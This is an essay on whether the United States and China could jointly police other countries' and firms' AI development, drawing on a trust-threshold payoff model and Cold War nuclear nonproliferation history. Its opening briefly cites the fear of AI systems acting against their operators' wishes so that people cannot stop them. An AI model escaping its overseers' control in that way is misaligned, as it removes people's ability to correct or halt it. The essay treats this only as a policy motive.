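# Could the United States and China Trust Each Other Enough to Police Other Countries' AI Together?

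## What joint policing asks of two rivals

Under joint policing of artificial intelligence, the United States and China would act together to stop others from building AI that both have agreed to forbid. Firms in these two countries build nearly all of the most capable AI models. People who propose such an arrangement mostly fear loss of control, in which AI systems act against the wishes of those who run them and people cannot stop them. Some worry more about a terrorist or a hostile government getting hold of a model that can plan cyberattacks or help design a pathogen. Either harm could cross borders, wherever the AI was built.

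A deal that binds only Washington and Beijing therefore leaves developers elsewhere free to continue. If both countries accepted a freeze, an agreed halt to more capable AI that leaves each side where it stands, one of those developers would eventually pass the frozen frontier. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give rough estimates of how much time a pause would buy in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a worldwide halt. An American pause alone might buy around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An American–Chinese pause without enforcement elsewhere would probably fail within a couple of years, when the next developer reached the frontier. They add that nobody knows how far the present frontier is from the superintelligence they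 want to prevent, so a developer that reached it might still have a long way to go.

### Whom the two would police, and with what

A third party is any state, firm or group outside the two powers' governments and national AI projects. This includes private companies in California and Beijing, so much of the policing would happen inside the United States and China.

Allied states such as France or South Korea rely on one power for protection, which gives that power leverage over them but also a reason not to use it. Acting jointly adds most with non-aligned states such as India, which can deal with both powers and may move closer to one if the other pressures them alone. Private firms can move staff abroad or rent computing in another country. Developers of open-weight models publish a model's parameters so that anyone can run or alter it. No government can recall those copies, so any control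 has to come before publication. Criminal groups are unlikely to train a leading model, since that takes thousands of specialised chips, but they can steal or download one.

The gentler tools restrict the supply of AI chips. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft agreement, notes that few companies make the hardware. Nvidia and other American firms design most AI chips, TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all of them, the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, and three Korean and American companies dominate memory production. Export controls on these companies' products would deprive a country outside the agreement of compute, the chips and processing time used to train and run AI models. Its existing stock would also shrink as chips wore out and went out of date. The team would add inspections at 24 hours' notice, import bans on AI services from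 countries that stay out, and rules that forbid citizens to fund, teach or staff banned research anywhere. Countries that join would get access to supervised computing for permitted uses.

If that fails, the team's plan escalates from sanctions to cyber operations against the project, then to seizing or disabling its hardware, and in extreme cases to destroying it. The plan's historical models are the sanctions on North Korea and the repeated sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme. North Korea kept its nuclear weapons despite the sanctions, and the Iranian precedent is not wholly reassuring either.

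The two powers need each other more for some of these measures than for others. Washington and its allies hold most of the choke points in the chip trade and can restrict exports without Beijing's cooperation, at least until China's own chip industry matures. But attacking a data centre in a country that China protects could start a war if China had not consented.

### The standing in late 2026

American developers lead, Chinese ones follow by roughly half a year, and the rest of the world trails both. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in early December 2026, puts China six to seven months behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, similarly found an average lag of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14. In late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the index of the benchmarking firm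 Artificial Analysis, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Ahmed (2026) in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Ahmed thinks the lag could grow to nine months as Washington tightens the rules on renting chips abroad. ChinaTalk also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times the compute of their Chinese rivals. Outside the two countries, the nearest developer is Mistral of France. In October its Large 4 scored 38 on an older version of the Artificial Analysis index, while at least five Chinese open-weight models scored between 39 and 46, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. Those scores are not comparable with the November ones. Mistral published the model's weights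 later in October.

Not everyone accepts the half-year figure. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, had eliminated a lead that the US government's testing centre had put at about eight months in April. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave the difference in performance as around 3 percent, the lowest on record. ChinaTalk would add about two months to the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months before release. A few points on a test and a few months of lead time can describe the same gap, and each government may prefer the measure that suits it. That matters for a freeze because the two sides would first have to agree on what they were freezing.

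MIRI's "couple of years" looks generous as an estimate of how long a freeze without policing would last, because in the October scores Mistral's model beat one version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, at 36, and sat one point below another DeepSeek model. But ChinaTalk describes how Chinese laboratories benefit from following American ones. They train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that already work, and buy training data once the price has dropped. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without that help, and concludes that the United States could slow down alone and lose less of its lead than people expect. By the same logic, a third-country developer would find it harder to advance once both leaders had stopped. A freeze without policing would then last longer than the October scores suggest, though nobody has measured how much longer.

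Open-weight models complicate joint policing because anyone can download them. Most of China's AI companies publish the weights of their best models, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. By Epoch AI's measure, the best open-weight models were on average only four months behind the best closed ones in the first five months of 2026. A freeze that began tomorrow would leave those models in circulation.

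### Two kinds of promise

Each power would promise to keep the agreed limits itself and to work hard to make others keep them, including firms on its own soil. A government might reasonably believe the first promise and doubt the second.

Inspectors can check restraint by looking for physical evidence. Training a leading model takes a great many chips, which they can count, and the buildings that house them draw a lot of power. Even so, Scher and colleagues expect each side to assume that the other is hiding some chips. Effort to enforce the ban on others is harder to observe. If smuggled chips reach a banned project through a partner's port, the partner may have deliberately let them through, or its customs officers may have missed them. The outcome is the same either way, and illegal production of the banned gas CFC-11 in eastern China raised this problem in the 2010s. Strict enforcement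 against others doesn't prove restraint either, because a power that secretly runs a forbidden project has a strong reason to shut down its competitors.

### Four doubts about the partner

Suspicion often starts with clients, the states and firms that depend on one of the two powers for chips, models, money or protection. A patron may want to arm its clients, or at least spare them from enforcement. The MIRI Technical Governance Team counts dependence as an advantage because most countries with many advanced chips rely heavily on trade and technology from the United States, China or both, and so would yield to pressure. But that dependence also lets a patron make exceptions for its friends. Mistral trained Large 4 on Nvidia chips, and a Chinese official might ask whether Washington would cut off an ally's leading AI company. An American official could ask whether Beijing would cut off a country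 whose ministries run on Chinese models.

Another risk is covert outsourcing, which means placing a forbidden project in another country or firm so that it does not count as one's own. MIRI's team warns that every country outside the agreement offers members a place to hide research, and that this possibility alone erodes trust among them. Joint policing could even make hiding easier, because a power that monitors a third country is also well placed to conceal a project there. Firms can already rent computing remotely and train their models far from where they are based. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026, in Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*, that a ban on selling chips to China would make no sense if Chinese firms could rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere.

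Either power might enforce the rules half-heartedly without any secret plan to do so. A country that polices loses export sales and goodwill abroad and angers its own companies, while the safety benefits everyone, so each power would like the other to do more of it. ChinaTalk describes a grey market in China that resells access to Anthropic's Claude through overseas proxies, with some sellers passing on customers' prompts and the model's answers as training data. Washington could read that as official tolerance, though grey markets also survive where police are simply busy with other work. In September, President Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Beijing could fairly wonder how hard he would press American companies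 on China's behalf.

Two partners acting in good faith may still fear different things. Bessent told an audience in New York on 10 November that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide", although they had agreed to alert each other to serious AI incidents. In the interview later that month, he claimed that any AI-based attack now comes from Chinese models that have spread worldwide. If he believes that, the third parties he most wants to police are China's own companies.

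However, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents in their original languages and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), written for Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, is less hopeful. It stresses disagreement over the role of the United Nations and over the values that AI rules should reflect. Siddiqui and colleagues gathered their documents in April 2024, and one of the most important, President Biden's executive order on AI, has since been revoked. Their comparison also shows only which risks each side names, while joint policing would depend on how much each would give up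 to avert them.

### How much trust is enough

Trust here means a belief about the partner's preferences. A trustworthy partner would rather enforce together than cheat while the other side enforces. An untrustworthy one would rather cheat, by arming a client state, outsourcing covertly or leaving its own firms alone. Neither government can see which kind of partner it faces, so each has to estimate the probability, *p*, that the other is trustworthy.

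A power deciding whether to enforce then faces four possible results, each with a payoff to itself:

| | Partner enforces | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Power enforces** | R | S |
| **Power cheats** | T | P |

R is the value of enforcing together, and P is what remains when neither enforces. S is what a power gets when it enforces but its partner cheats. The power has spent money and annoyed its friends while the partner's clients or hidden projects moved ahead. T is what a power gains by cheating on a partner that keeps its word.

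Assume that a trustworthy partner enforces and an untrustworthy one cheats. Enforcing then yields R with probability *p* and S otherwise, while cheating yields T with probability *p* and P otherwise. Enforcing pays when

*p*R + (1 − *p*)S ≥ *p*T + (1 − *p*)P.

Collecting terms gives *p*(R − T) ≥ (1 − *p*)(P − S). If R exceeds T and P exceeds S, this becomes

*p* ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

The right-hand side is the trust threshold, the minimum probability of a trustworthy partner that makes joint policing worth the risk. P − S is how much worse it is to be betrayed than never to have tried joint policing. R − T is how much better it is to work with an honest partner than to exploit one.

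Suppose R = 10, T = 6, P = 2 and S = −6. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has estimated the real ones. Betrayal leaves the power 8 worse off (P − S), and honest cooperation is worth 4 more than exploitation (R − T), so the threshold is 8/12, or about 0.67. The power should enforce only if it thinks the probability that its partner is trustworthy is at least two in three. If it can catch cheating early and resume its own work quickly, so that S rises to −1, the threshold falls to 3/7, or about 0.43. A government that puts the probability at one half would refuse the first arrangement and accept the second, without changing its opinion of the partner. If S rises above P, so that enforcing alone is better than leaving third parties unpoliced, the government needs no trust to enforce.

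When T exceeds R, cheating is the better choice against an honest partner and, as long as P exceeds S, against a dishonest one too, so no amount of trust helps. With T = 12 and the other original numbers unchanged, the formula gives 1.33, but a probability cannot exceed 1. A government may be in this position if it cares mostly about its gains relative to its rival's and sees little danger in AI built elsewhere. Fear of losing control of AI has the opposite effect because it raises the value of both sides enforcing. A difference in fears could therefore damage joint policing more than doubts about the partner's honesty could.

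The model is also too optimistic in assuming that a trustworthy partner always enforces. Such a partner has doubts of its own and may hold back because of them. If *q* is the chance that it goes ahead, the power now needs *p* times *q* to reach the threshold. With the original numbers and *q* at 0.8, *p* has to be at least 0.83, and if *q* drops below two thirds, even certainty about the partner's good intentions is not enough. So each government has to convince the other of its good intentions as well as be convinced of the other's, perhaps through costly signals, which are acts that a state with bad intentions would lose too much by imitating.

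## American and Soviet soundings about China's bomb, 1961–1973

The closest precedent for joint policing dates from the Cold War. In the early 1960s American officials repeatedly asked the Soviet Union to help stop China from building a nuclear bomb, and the Soviets declined. In 1969 a Soviet official asked how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear plants, and the Americans did not go along with the idea. The two powers had nuclear weapons and distrusted each other, and each at some point saw a Chinese bomb as a danger. Historians know the Soviet side mostly from what Soviet officials told Americans, so they must partly infer Soviet motives.

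### Kennedy's approaches to Moscow

China started its nuclear weapons programme in 1955, at first with Soviet help. Moscow ended that help in 1959, before delivering a promised sample bomb, and called its specialists home in 1960. Relations between the two communist governments kept worsening, and John F. Kennedy, who became US president in 1961, hoped to exploit the quarrel.

Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, use declassified American documents to reconstruct what followed. Kennedy brought up the Chinese bomb with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, at their summit in Vienna in June 1961. Khrushchev, who had not accepted that the break with China was permanent, showed no interest. By January 1963 Kennedy considered a nuclear China "intolerable", as his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA. Later that month Kennedy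 told his National Security Council that the main purpose of the nuclear test ban he was negotiating with Moscow was to halt or delay China's bomb. The next day Averell Harriman, a veteran diplomat, sent him the outline of a bargain. The Soviets feared a nuclear-armed Germany as much as Washington feared a nuclear-armed China, so the two governments could agree to prevent both, and could threaten to destroy China's facilities if it refused to stop.

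The Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, how to persuade or force China to accept a test ban. Their reply of 29 April 1963 listed options ranging from diplomatic pressure and propaganda to sabotage, a naval blockade, conventional air raids and a tactical nuclear strike on a Chinese target. General Curtis LeMay, their acting chairman, thought open military force unrealistic because China might sign a treaty under duress and then break it, and an American attack could bring retaliation and a wider war. He saw much better prospects with Moscow's help, or at least its approval, which would leave China without a protector. Soviet cooperation in an air strike, he wrote, could "well be the difference between escalation and quick acquiescence".

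The Chiefs doubted that Moscow would agree. According to Burr and Richelson's *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (2001), the Chiefs also overrated Moscow's influence in Beijing because they hadn't grasped how deep the Sino-Soviet split had become.

Over lunch on 17 May, Bundy nevertheless proposed a "private and serious exchange of views" on China's nuclear programme to Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador. Dobrynin wanted to talk about Germany instead. He objected to the multilateral force, a planned NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles that would give West Germany and other allies without bombs a share in decisions about the missiles' use. He told Bundy that such American plans did not make it easier for his government to deal with China's ambitions.

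In July Harriman went to Moscow to conclude the test ban. On the 15th Kennedy instructed him to find out whether Khrushchev would act against China's programme himself or accept American action against it. Khrushchev deflected the subject with a joke at their first meeting that day. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that when he asked about China, Khrushchev looked around the table, asked where it was, and suggested that Harriman go to Peking if he could get a visa. Three days later Harriman cabled that he had raised China whenever he could, without result. Before the talks ended, Khrushchev did say that a nuclear-armed China would become more restrained, since those who lack such weapons shout the loudest.

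### Why Moscow refused

Hughes (1963), in *Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition Of A Nuclear-Weapons Capability*, a State Department intelligence report, collected what Soviet leaders had been telling foreigners that summer. Khrushchev denied that there was a threat and claimed to be no more worried about a Chinese bomb than about the British and French ones. He argued that exploding a device was not the same as building an arsenal, which only the United States and the Soviet Union had the economic might to do. But he was evasive when asked whether Chinese missiles might one day point at the Soviet Union. Hughes did not quite believe him, and thought Moscow certainly opposed the Chinese programme and might even dread it.

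Khrushchev could hardly plot against another socialist state, whatever he thought privately. A Chinese delegation led by Deng Xiaoping had just broken off bitter ideological talks in Moscow, and the Soviet and Chinese governments were competing for the loyalty of communist parties around the world. If word had leaked that Khrushchev was discussing an attack on China with the Americans, Mao would quickly have won that competition.

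Khrushchev was willing to isolate China, though. In *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, Harriman theorized that Khrushchev wanted as many countries as possible to sign the test ban so that China would be alone in refusing. A Soviet editor had told him that poorer countries, above all in Africa, would then put extreme pressure on China. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the treaty on 5 August. Two days later China's ambassador in Warsaw complained to his American counterpart that the nuclear powers could use it to consolidate their monopoly, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* (1963). In October the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, acknowledged to Kennedy that an agreement against spreading nuclear weapons would make China's political position more difficult.

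Moscow worked with Washington against its former ally in ways it could publicly defend as steps towards peace. The test ban bound both powers, which gave them some standing to criticise countries that stayed out. It had little effect on China's engineers, who exploded their first bomb 14 months later.

### The multilateral force as a bargaining chip

Dobrynin's complaint about the NATO fleet reflected a real Soviet concern. Hughes found that the only danger Soviet officials admitted in a Chinese bomb was that it would encourage the spread of nuclear weapons in the West, especially to West Germany. They argued that they could not oppose German weapons while arming China, and they threatened to spread missiles among their own allies if NATO went ahead with the fleet. Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, had told Dobrynin in April that no government in the force could use the weapons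 on its own, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, April 12, between Rusk and Dobrynin*. Bundy added at the May lunch that the fleet would tie West Germany more closely to NATO and restrain its nationalists, but neither argument persuaded the Soviets.

Some officials in Washington wanted to trade the force away. Arthur Barber, a Pentagon official, wrote a paper outlining measures that began with political persuasion, led by Moscow, and ended with joint American and Soviet air strikes on a small number of Chinese installations. He believed that the Soviets would never support such measures unless Washington dropped or substantially changed the force. At a cabinet meeting a few weeks before Harriman's trip, Kennedy raised the possibility of giving it up. Bundy regarded it as a bargaining point. Rusk objected that it "involved the Allies so deeply" that the United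 States could not abandon it then, and Kennedy did not press him.

Rusk's objection had some merit. The United States had spent years telling its allies that they would have a say in nuclear decisions, and breaking that promise in a private deal with Moscow would have shown them that American promises were unreliable. Each power was in effect asking the other to control a current or former dependant, and each found its own more awkward to deal with than the other's.

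Giving up the proposed NATO nuclear force probably would not have secured Soviet help with an air strike on China. William Foster, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said in 1964 that Kennedy had been willing to sacrifice the force in return for Soviet help against China, "if necessary physically". But Khrushchev had to protect his standing among communists whether or not West Germany gained access to nuclear missiles. Washington later let the force lapse, which cleared the way for the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. That treaty dealt with future nuclear states, and even after it the United States and the Soviet Union did not act jointly against China's arsenal.

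In terms of the trust threshold, Khrushchev seems to have valued joint action against China (R) less than staying out of it (T), so more trust in American honesty would not have helped. Kennedy's advisers were right to look for ways to change the payoffs instead of trying to convince Moscow of their sincerity, but they didn't have enough to offer, or were unwilling to offer it.

### Whether Kennedy meant it

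Historians have argued about how serious the American proposals were. Gordon Chang, who first documented the discussions in 1988, portrayed Kennedy as prepared to use force. Bundy replied in a book published that year that the discussions had been "talk, not serious planning or real intent". Burr and Richelson side with Chang, pointing out that Bundy himself passed Kennedy's instructions to the CIA and approached Dobrynin.

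American officials talked loosely about attacking China's nuclear sites. At a White House meeting on 21 June 1963, Foster remarked that if the United States and the Soviet Union could get together, they could handle the Chinese "even if it required an accidental drop on their facilities". The government censored those words when it published the record, but Unredacted, the blog of the National Security Archive in Washington, later printed them from the diary of Glenn Seaborg, who headed the Atomic Energy Commission. Foster also recalled that Kennedy would "think out loud" about sending an anonymous plane to bomb the Chinese sites.

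The Americans were also making plans, and made more after Khrushchev's refusal. On 31 July the Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs for a plan to cripple the programme by conventional bombing, and they delivered one in December. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's ruler, came to Washington and proposed commando raids. Kennedy asked him whether 300 to 500 men could fly to a site as remote as Baotou without being shot down. Kennedy wanted to avoid another Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961. The CIA and Taiwan nevertheless agreed to set up a group to study the idea.

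Bundy was therefore wrong to deny serious planning. Intent is harder to judge, because military staffs prepare many plans that no president expects to use. The instruction to Harriman is the best evidence for Chang's view, because asking Khrushchev whether he would accept American action carried a diplomatic risk that discussing it in the Cabinet Room did not. But the question committed Kennedy to nothing, and he died in November before anyone had given him a finished plan. Like the historians, Khrushchev had to judge American intent, but he had more at stake. If he had shown interest and the Americans had then backed out, he would have been exposed as a conspirator against a socialist country and gained nothing.

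The planners also misjudged the target. American analysts believed that Baotou housed a reactor making plutonium for the bomb, but China was enriching uranium at Lanzhou, in a plant that the analysts thought was behind schedule. A raid on Baotou would have left that plant standing. The Soviets had helped to plan the early programme and may have known more about it, although Khrushchev claimed not to know how far it had got. If the Soviets had been willing to cooperate, their information might have been as useful as their bombers.

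### Robert Johnson's finding and the last approach

While Kennedy was looking for ways to stop China's bomb, a State Department planner named Robert Johnson asked how much harm it would do. By October 1963 he had concluded that it would not change the balance of military power in Asia for the indefinite future. Because American forces could destroy China, which could not strike back at the United States, he thought Chinese leaders would be very unlikely to use a nuclear weapon first unless they faced a serious attack on the mainland. He expected the political effects to be worse, since nearby countries might lose confidence in American protection and make terms with Beijing. He recommended reassuring those countries and keeping enough conventional forces in the region to make the reassurance believable.

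In April 1964 Johnson estimated that an attack destroying the known sites would delay China's nuclear program by perhaps four or five years. He thought China would probably rebuild underground and might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and that Washington could not be sure it had found every target. He considered Soviet acquiescence "highly unlikely". He conceded that a successful attack would remove India's most immediate reason to build its own bomb.

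Bundy complained that a summary of Johnson's work "defused the issue too much". George Rathjens, an official at Foster's agency, objected later that year that losing two or three great cities would hurt the United States far more than China, and that Johnson had given too little weight to the effect on other countries. Later events supported Johnson's main point, since China did not turn on its neighbours after it had the bomb. Rathjens had a stronger case on the spread of weapons. Soon after the Chinese test, American intelligence reported that the leaders of India and Japan were considering their own nuclear programmes, and India exploded a device in 1974.

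Johnson's work weakened the case for joint policing inside the American government. Kennedy had been ready to sacrifice a great deal to prevent a Chinese bomb because he thought it intolerable, and he had decided this before anyone in his government had analysed the consequences in detail. Once officials had read an argument that they could live with the bomb, the sacrifice seemed too great. Proposals to police AI depend on a similar judgement about harm that has not yet happened, and a reassuring study in Washington or Beijing could undo an agreement as easily as cheating could.

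President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers, including Rusk, Bundy, the defence secretary Robert McNamara and the CIA director John McCone, discussed the question on 15 September 1964 (McCone 1964, *Memorandum for the Record*). They decided to let the test go ahead rather than launch an unprovoked attack alone. But they were still interested in acting with Moscow, through a joint warning or even a preventive strike, and the president approved approaching the Soviets again.

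The moment looked promising because Khrushchev had threatened that same day to defend the Soviet border with China by all available means, including modern "weapons of annihilation". But when Bundy saw Dobrynin on 25 September, the ambassador blamed the quarrel with China on Mao's "personal megalomania" and took a Chinese bomb for granted. He said the bomb would have no importance against the Soviet Union or the United States, and that its psychological effect in Asia did not concern his government. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

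### The Soviet question of 1969

Less than five years later, China and the Soviet Union were fighting on their border. Chinese troops fired on a Soviet patrol on an island in the Ussuri River on 2 March 1969, killing about 50 soldiers, and another bloody clash followed in Xinjiang on 13 August. On 18 August Boris Davydov, a KGB officer posing as a diplomat, asked William Stearman, a Vietnam specialist at the State Department, how the United States would react if the Soviet Union solved one problem of nuclear proliferation by attacking China's weapons facilities.

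*The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr 2001) includes the American record of the conversation and the arguments it caused. The State Department treated Davydov's question as a "curiosity" and put the chance of a Soviet attack at less than fifty-fifty. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote on a memo, "I disagree with State analysis. Soviets would not ask such questions lightly." Burr leaves open whether Davydov was testing American reactions to a real plan, helping to frighten the Chinese, or both.

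At least one official, William Hyland of Kissinger's staff, saw advantages in a Soviet attack. He argued that a limited war between China and the Soviet Union would be "by no means a disaster for the US" and might solve the problem of China's nuclear weapons. Kissinger praised his analysis. But the State Department's outside consultants warned that a Soviet strike would destabilise Asia and Europe, and advised Washington to avoid "any whiff of collusion". Allen Whiting, a China scholar who had briefed Kissinger shortly before Davydov's lunchtime question reached him, went further. He argued that China's need for a counterweight to the Soviet Union gave Washington an opening, which it would lose if Beijing suspected a deal with Moscow.

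Kissinger took a similar line, warning Nixon on 29 September that the Soviets were trying to give the impression that they were secretly consulting Washington. He proposed that American diplomats deplore the reports of a planned strike. Nixon initialled the request, but the instruction may never have been sent, because China and the Soviet Union were by then moving towards border talks. Beijing dropped its demand that Moscow recognise the old border treaties as unequal so that the talks could start, and CIA analysts concluded that it had "flinched" under Soviet threats. If rumours of American consent to a strike added to that pressure, Moscow benefited from them without Washington's agreement.

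The Americans also gained. Zhou Enlai, China's premier, told the French ambassador he had noticed that Washington was not trying to worsen the quarrel. That autumn Nixon withdrew a destroyer patrol from the Taiwan Strait, and China responded by releasing two Americans whose yacht had strayed into its waters. Kissinger's secret trip to Beijing followed in 1971.

Leonid Brezhnev, Khrushchev's successor, raised the subject again in 1973. Kissinger writes in his memoirs that during a hunting trip near Moscow that May, Brezhnev told him something had to be done about China's growing nuclear power. Kissinger thought Brezhnev was asking the United States to acquiesce in an attack, and gave him no encouragement. Brezhnev also raised his worries about China with Nixon at their summit in June. By then Nixon had visited Beijing, and helping Moscow would have wrecked the opening to China, one of his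 main achievements.

### Why the two were never willing at the same time

Kennedy wanted to act against China's bomb when Khrushchev still hoped to repair his alliance with China. By the time the Soviets saw China as an enemy, Nixon wanted China as a counterweight to them. The two governments were out of step partly because China became more useful to Washington as it quarrelled more with Moscow. So the hostility that made the Soviets willing to strike also gave the Americans a reason to refuse. In October 1963, some of the State Department's Soviet specialists were already arguing that a small Chinese arsenal might deter the Soviet Union without threatening the United States, and that Washington should therefore not work with Moscow against it.

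The technical timing was no better. In 1963 an attack might have delayed the first bomb, but Khrushchev could still assume that a serious Chinese arsenal was many years away. By 1969 the danger was easier to see, but China already had weapons it could retaliate with.

A third country with an advanced AI project could divide the United States and China in the same way. If it fell out with Beijing, Washington might offer it chips and protection rather than help shut its project down, and Beijing would be tempted to do the same if the country fell out with Washington. The strength of that temptation depends on what the two powers fear. A government worried about hostile use can hope that a new friend will use its AI against the rival. That hope makes little sense for an AI its makers cannot control, so if Washington and Beijing both feared losing control, they would be more likely than Kennedy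 and Khrushchev were to be willing to act at the same time.

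## Each patron policing its own clients: nuclear weapons and the Pakistan exception

Washington and Moscow failed to agree about China's bomb, but in the same years they began working together to keep nuclear weapons from almost every other country. They largely wrote the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then divided the work of enforcing it, each pressuring its own client states. This gives each power a sphere of enforcement, the countries that it alone is responsible for policing. It requires less trust than a joint air strike because the two powers don't have to act together. But a patron can also excuse its own clients, as China and the United States both did with Pakistan.

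### A treaty written by two rivals

The United States and the Soviet Union jointly chaired the disarmament conference in Geneva. In August 1967 they presented it with identical drafts of a treaty, which opened for signature in July 1968. The five countries that had already exploded a nuclear device could keep their weapons, but those that joined promised not to pass them on or help anyone else build them. Other members promised not to acquire any and to let international inspectors check their nuclear plants.

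West Germany was the hardest problem. The Soviets wanted to keep it away from NATO's nuclear weapons altogether, while the Americans wanted to go on stationing bombs there under American guard. The final text bans the transfer of weapons, or of control over them, and does not mention stationing. American officials explained their reading of this to the Soviets, who didn't object. Each power then used offers and threats to get its own allies to sign.

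In May 1974 India exploded a device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The next year, the United States, the Soviet Union and five other nuclear exporters began meeting in London to agree on common conditions of sale, so that a buyer refused by one could not go to another. Bidgood and Potter, in *Cold War Lessons for Contemporary U.S.-Russian Nonproliferation Cooperation*, describe the Soviets as regular supporters of strict rules there. The United States sided with them more often than with France, West Germany or Japan, which had reactors and fuel plants to sell. For much of the Carter and Reagan presidencies, senior American and Soviet officials also met every six months to discuss the spread of nuclear weapons, and these meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

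### Why rivals would restrain their friends

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman tried to explain this cooperation in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015). In their account, a client that gets the bomb becomes stronger and gives the rival superpower another enemy to worry about, so until well into the 1960s each superpower saw advantages in letting selected clients have nuclear weapons. But a client with its own bomb needs its patron less. France tested one in 1960 and left NATO's military command six years later, and China went from the Soviet Union's junior partner to its enemy. Coe and Vaynman argue that these quarrels made both superpowers more willing to accept the burden of stopping the further spread of nuclear weapons.

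Neither superpower could do that alone. If Washington disarmed its friends while Moscow armed its own, the United States would lose ground, and a country under American pressure could turn to the Soviets for protection. Each superpower therefore needed the other to hold back, both to share the burden and to avoid being exploited. Coe and Vaynman call this collusion because the superpowers reached their understanding privately, sometimes disguised it, and left other states worse off.

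Even two superpowers could not have coerced every country capable of building a bomb. Most countries had to forgo one voluntarily, and most were willing to if their neighbours did the same. The treaty offered them that exchange, and the superpowers' readiness to coerce holdouts made the offer credible. Because most countries complied willingly, there were few enough holdouts for the superpowers to manage. Coe and Vaynman tested this argument using data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join the treaty or broke it. They found support for it and concluded that, contrary to earlier studies, the treaty had substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

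The historian Leopoldo Nuti disagrees in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), arguing that the main cause was the Soviet Union's growing ability to strike the United States. Once each side could destroy the other, and had come close to war over Berlin and Cuba, both wanted to stabilise Europe, which meant above all keeping West Germany from getting nuclear weapons. Nuti cites Balazs Szalontai's research on Soviet policy towards India, according to which India's criticism of the treaty in the late 1960s irritated Moscow because West Germany might copy it. A Soviet diplomat said that Indian or Pakistani weapons would cause no serious international tension, while German ones could lead to a third world war. When India tested its device, Moscow did not criticise the test, because West Germany had by then accepted the treaty and a nuclear India looked useful against China.

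Nuti probably better explains why the two powers wrote the treaty when they did. When Americans asked Soviet officials about China's bomb in 1963, the officials talked about little except Germany. But Coe and Vaynman's account of troublesome allies can explain why the cooperation continued where no German bomb was at stake, which fear of Germany cannot. The disagreement matters for AI because, if Nuti is right, two rivals will reliably police only a third party they both fear, and will overlook others when a more urgent need comes up.

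### South Korea and the limits of a patron's hold

South Korea fits Coe and Vaynman's account well. Its president, Park Chung-hee, started a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, around the time the United States withdrew one of its two army divisions from the country. His government then arranged to buy a French plant for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. American officials warned Seoul in 1975 that the purchase put at risk loans for its next power reactor, and perhaps its whole security relationship with the United States. South Korea ratified the treaty that year and cancelled the purchase in January 1976.

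This did not require the Soviets to trust American goodwill, because Washington had its own reason to act. An ally with its own bomb could have drawn the United States into a war in Korea that it didn't choose. Washington later did much the same in Taiwan, where it forced the closure of a research reactor in 1988 after a senior scientist who spied for the CIA had exposed weapons work. That also served China's interests, though Washington did not do it for China's sake.

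The Soviet Union made its Eastern European allies return used reactor fuel so that they could not extract plutonium from it. In 1985 it also got North Korea to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty by promising it power reactors. The Soviet Union collapsed before building them, and North Korea eventually left the treaty and tested a bomb. Moscow could control North Korea only while it had something to offer or withhold.

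### South Africa, August 1977

South Africa belonged to neither alliance, but it bought its nuclear equipment from Western countries and had no diplomatic relations with the Soviet Union. On 6 August 1977 the Soviets told the US government that South Africa was completing a nuclear weapon and had built an underground test site in the Kalahari Desert. South African engineers had drilled two shafts about 750 feet deep, according to History News Network's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR*. Leonid Brezhnev asked President Jimmy Carter for "energetic efforts" to prevent a new nuclear state, according to the National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa’s Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023). Brezhnev also wrote to the British prime minister, James Callaghan.

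On 10 August Warren Christopher, the acting secretary of state, sent the White House a draft reply to Brezhnev (Christopher 1977, *Response to Soviet Message on South Africa*). In it the United States said it had no evidence of a planned test and asked for the site's coordinates, size and layout so that it could judge for itself. Christopher also objected that Moscow had issued a press statement at the same time, although Washington had kept quiet in public about delicate cases it had raised with the Soviets.

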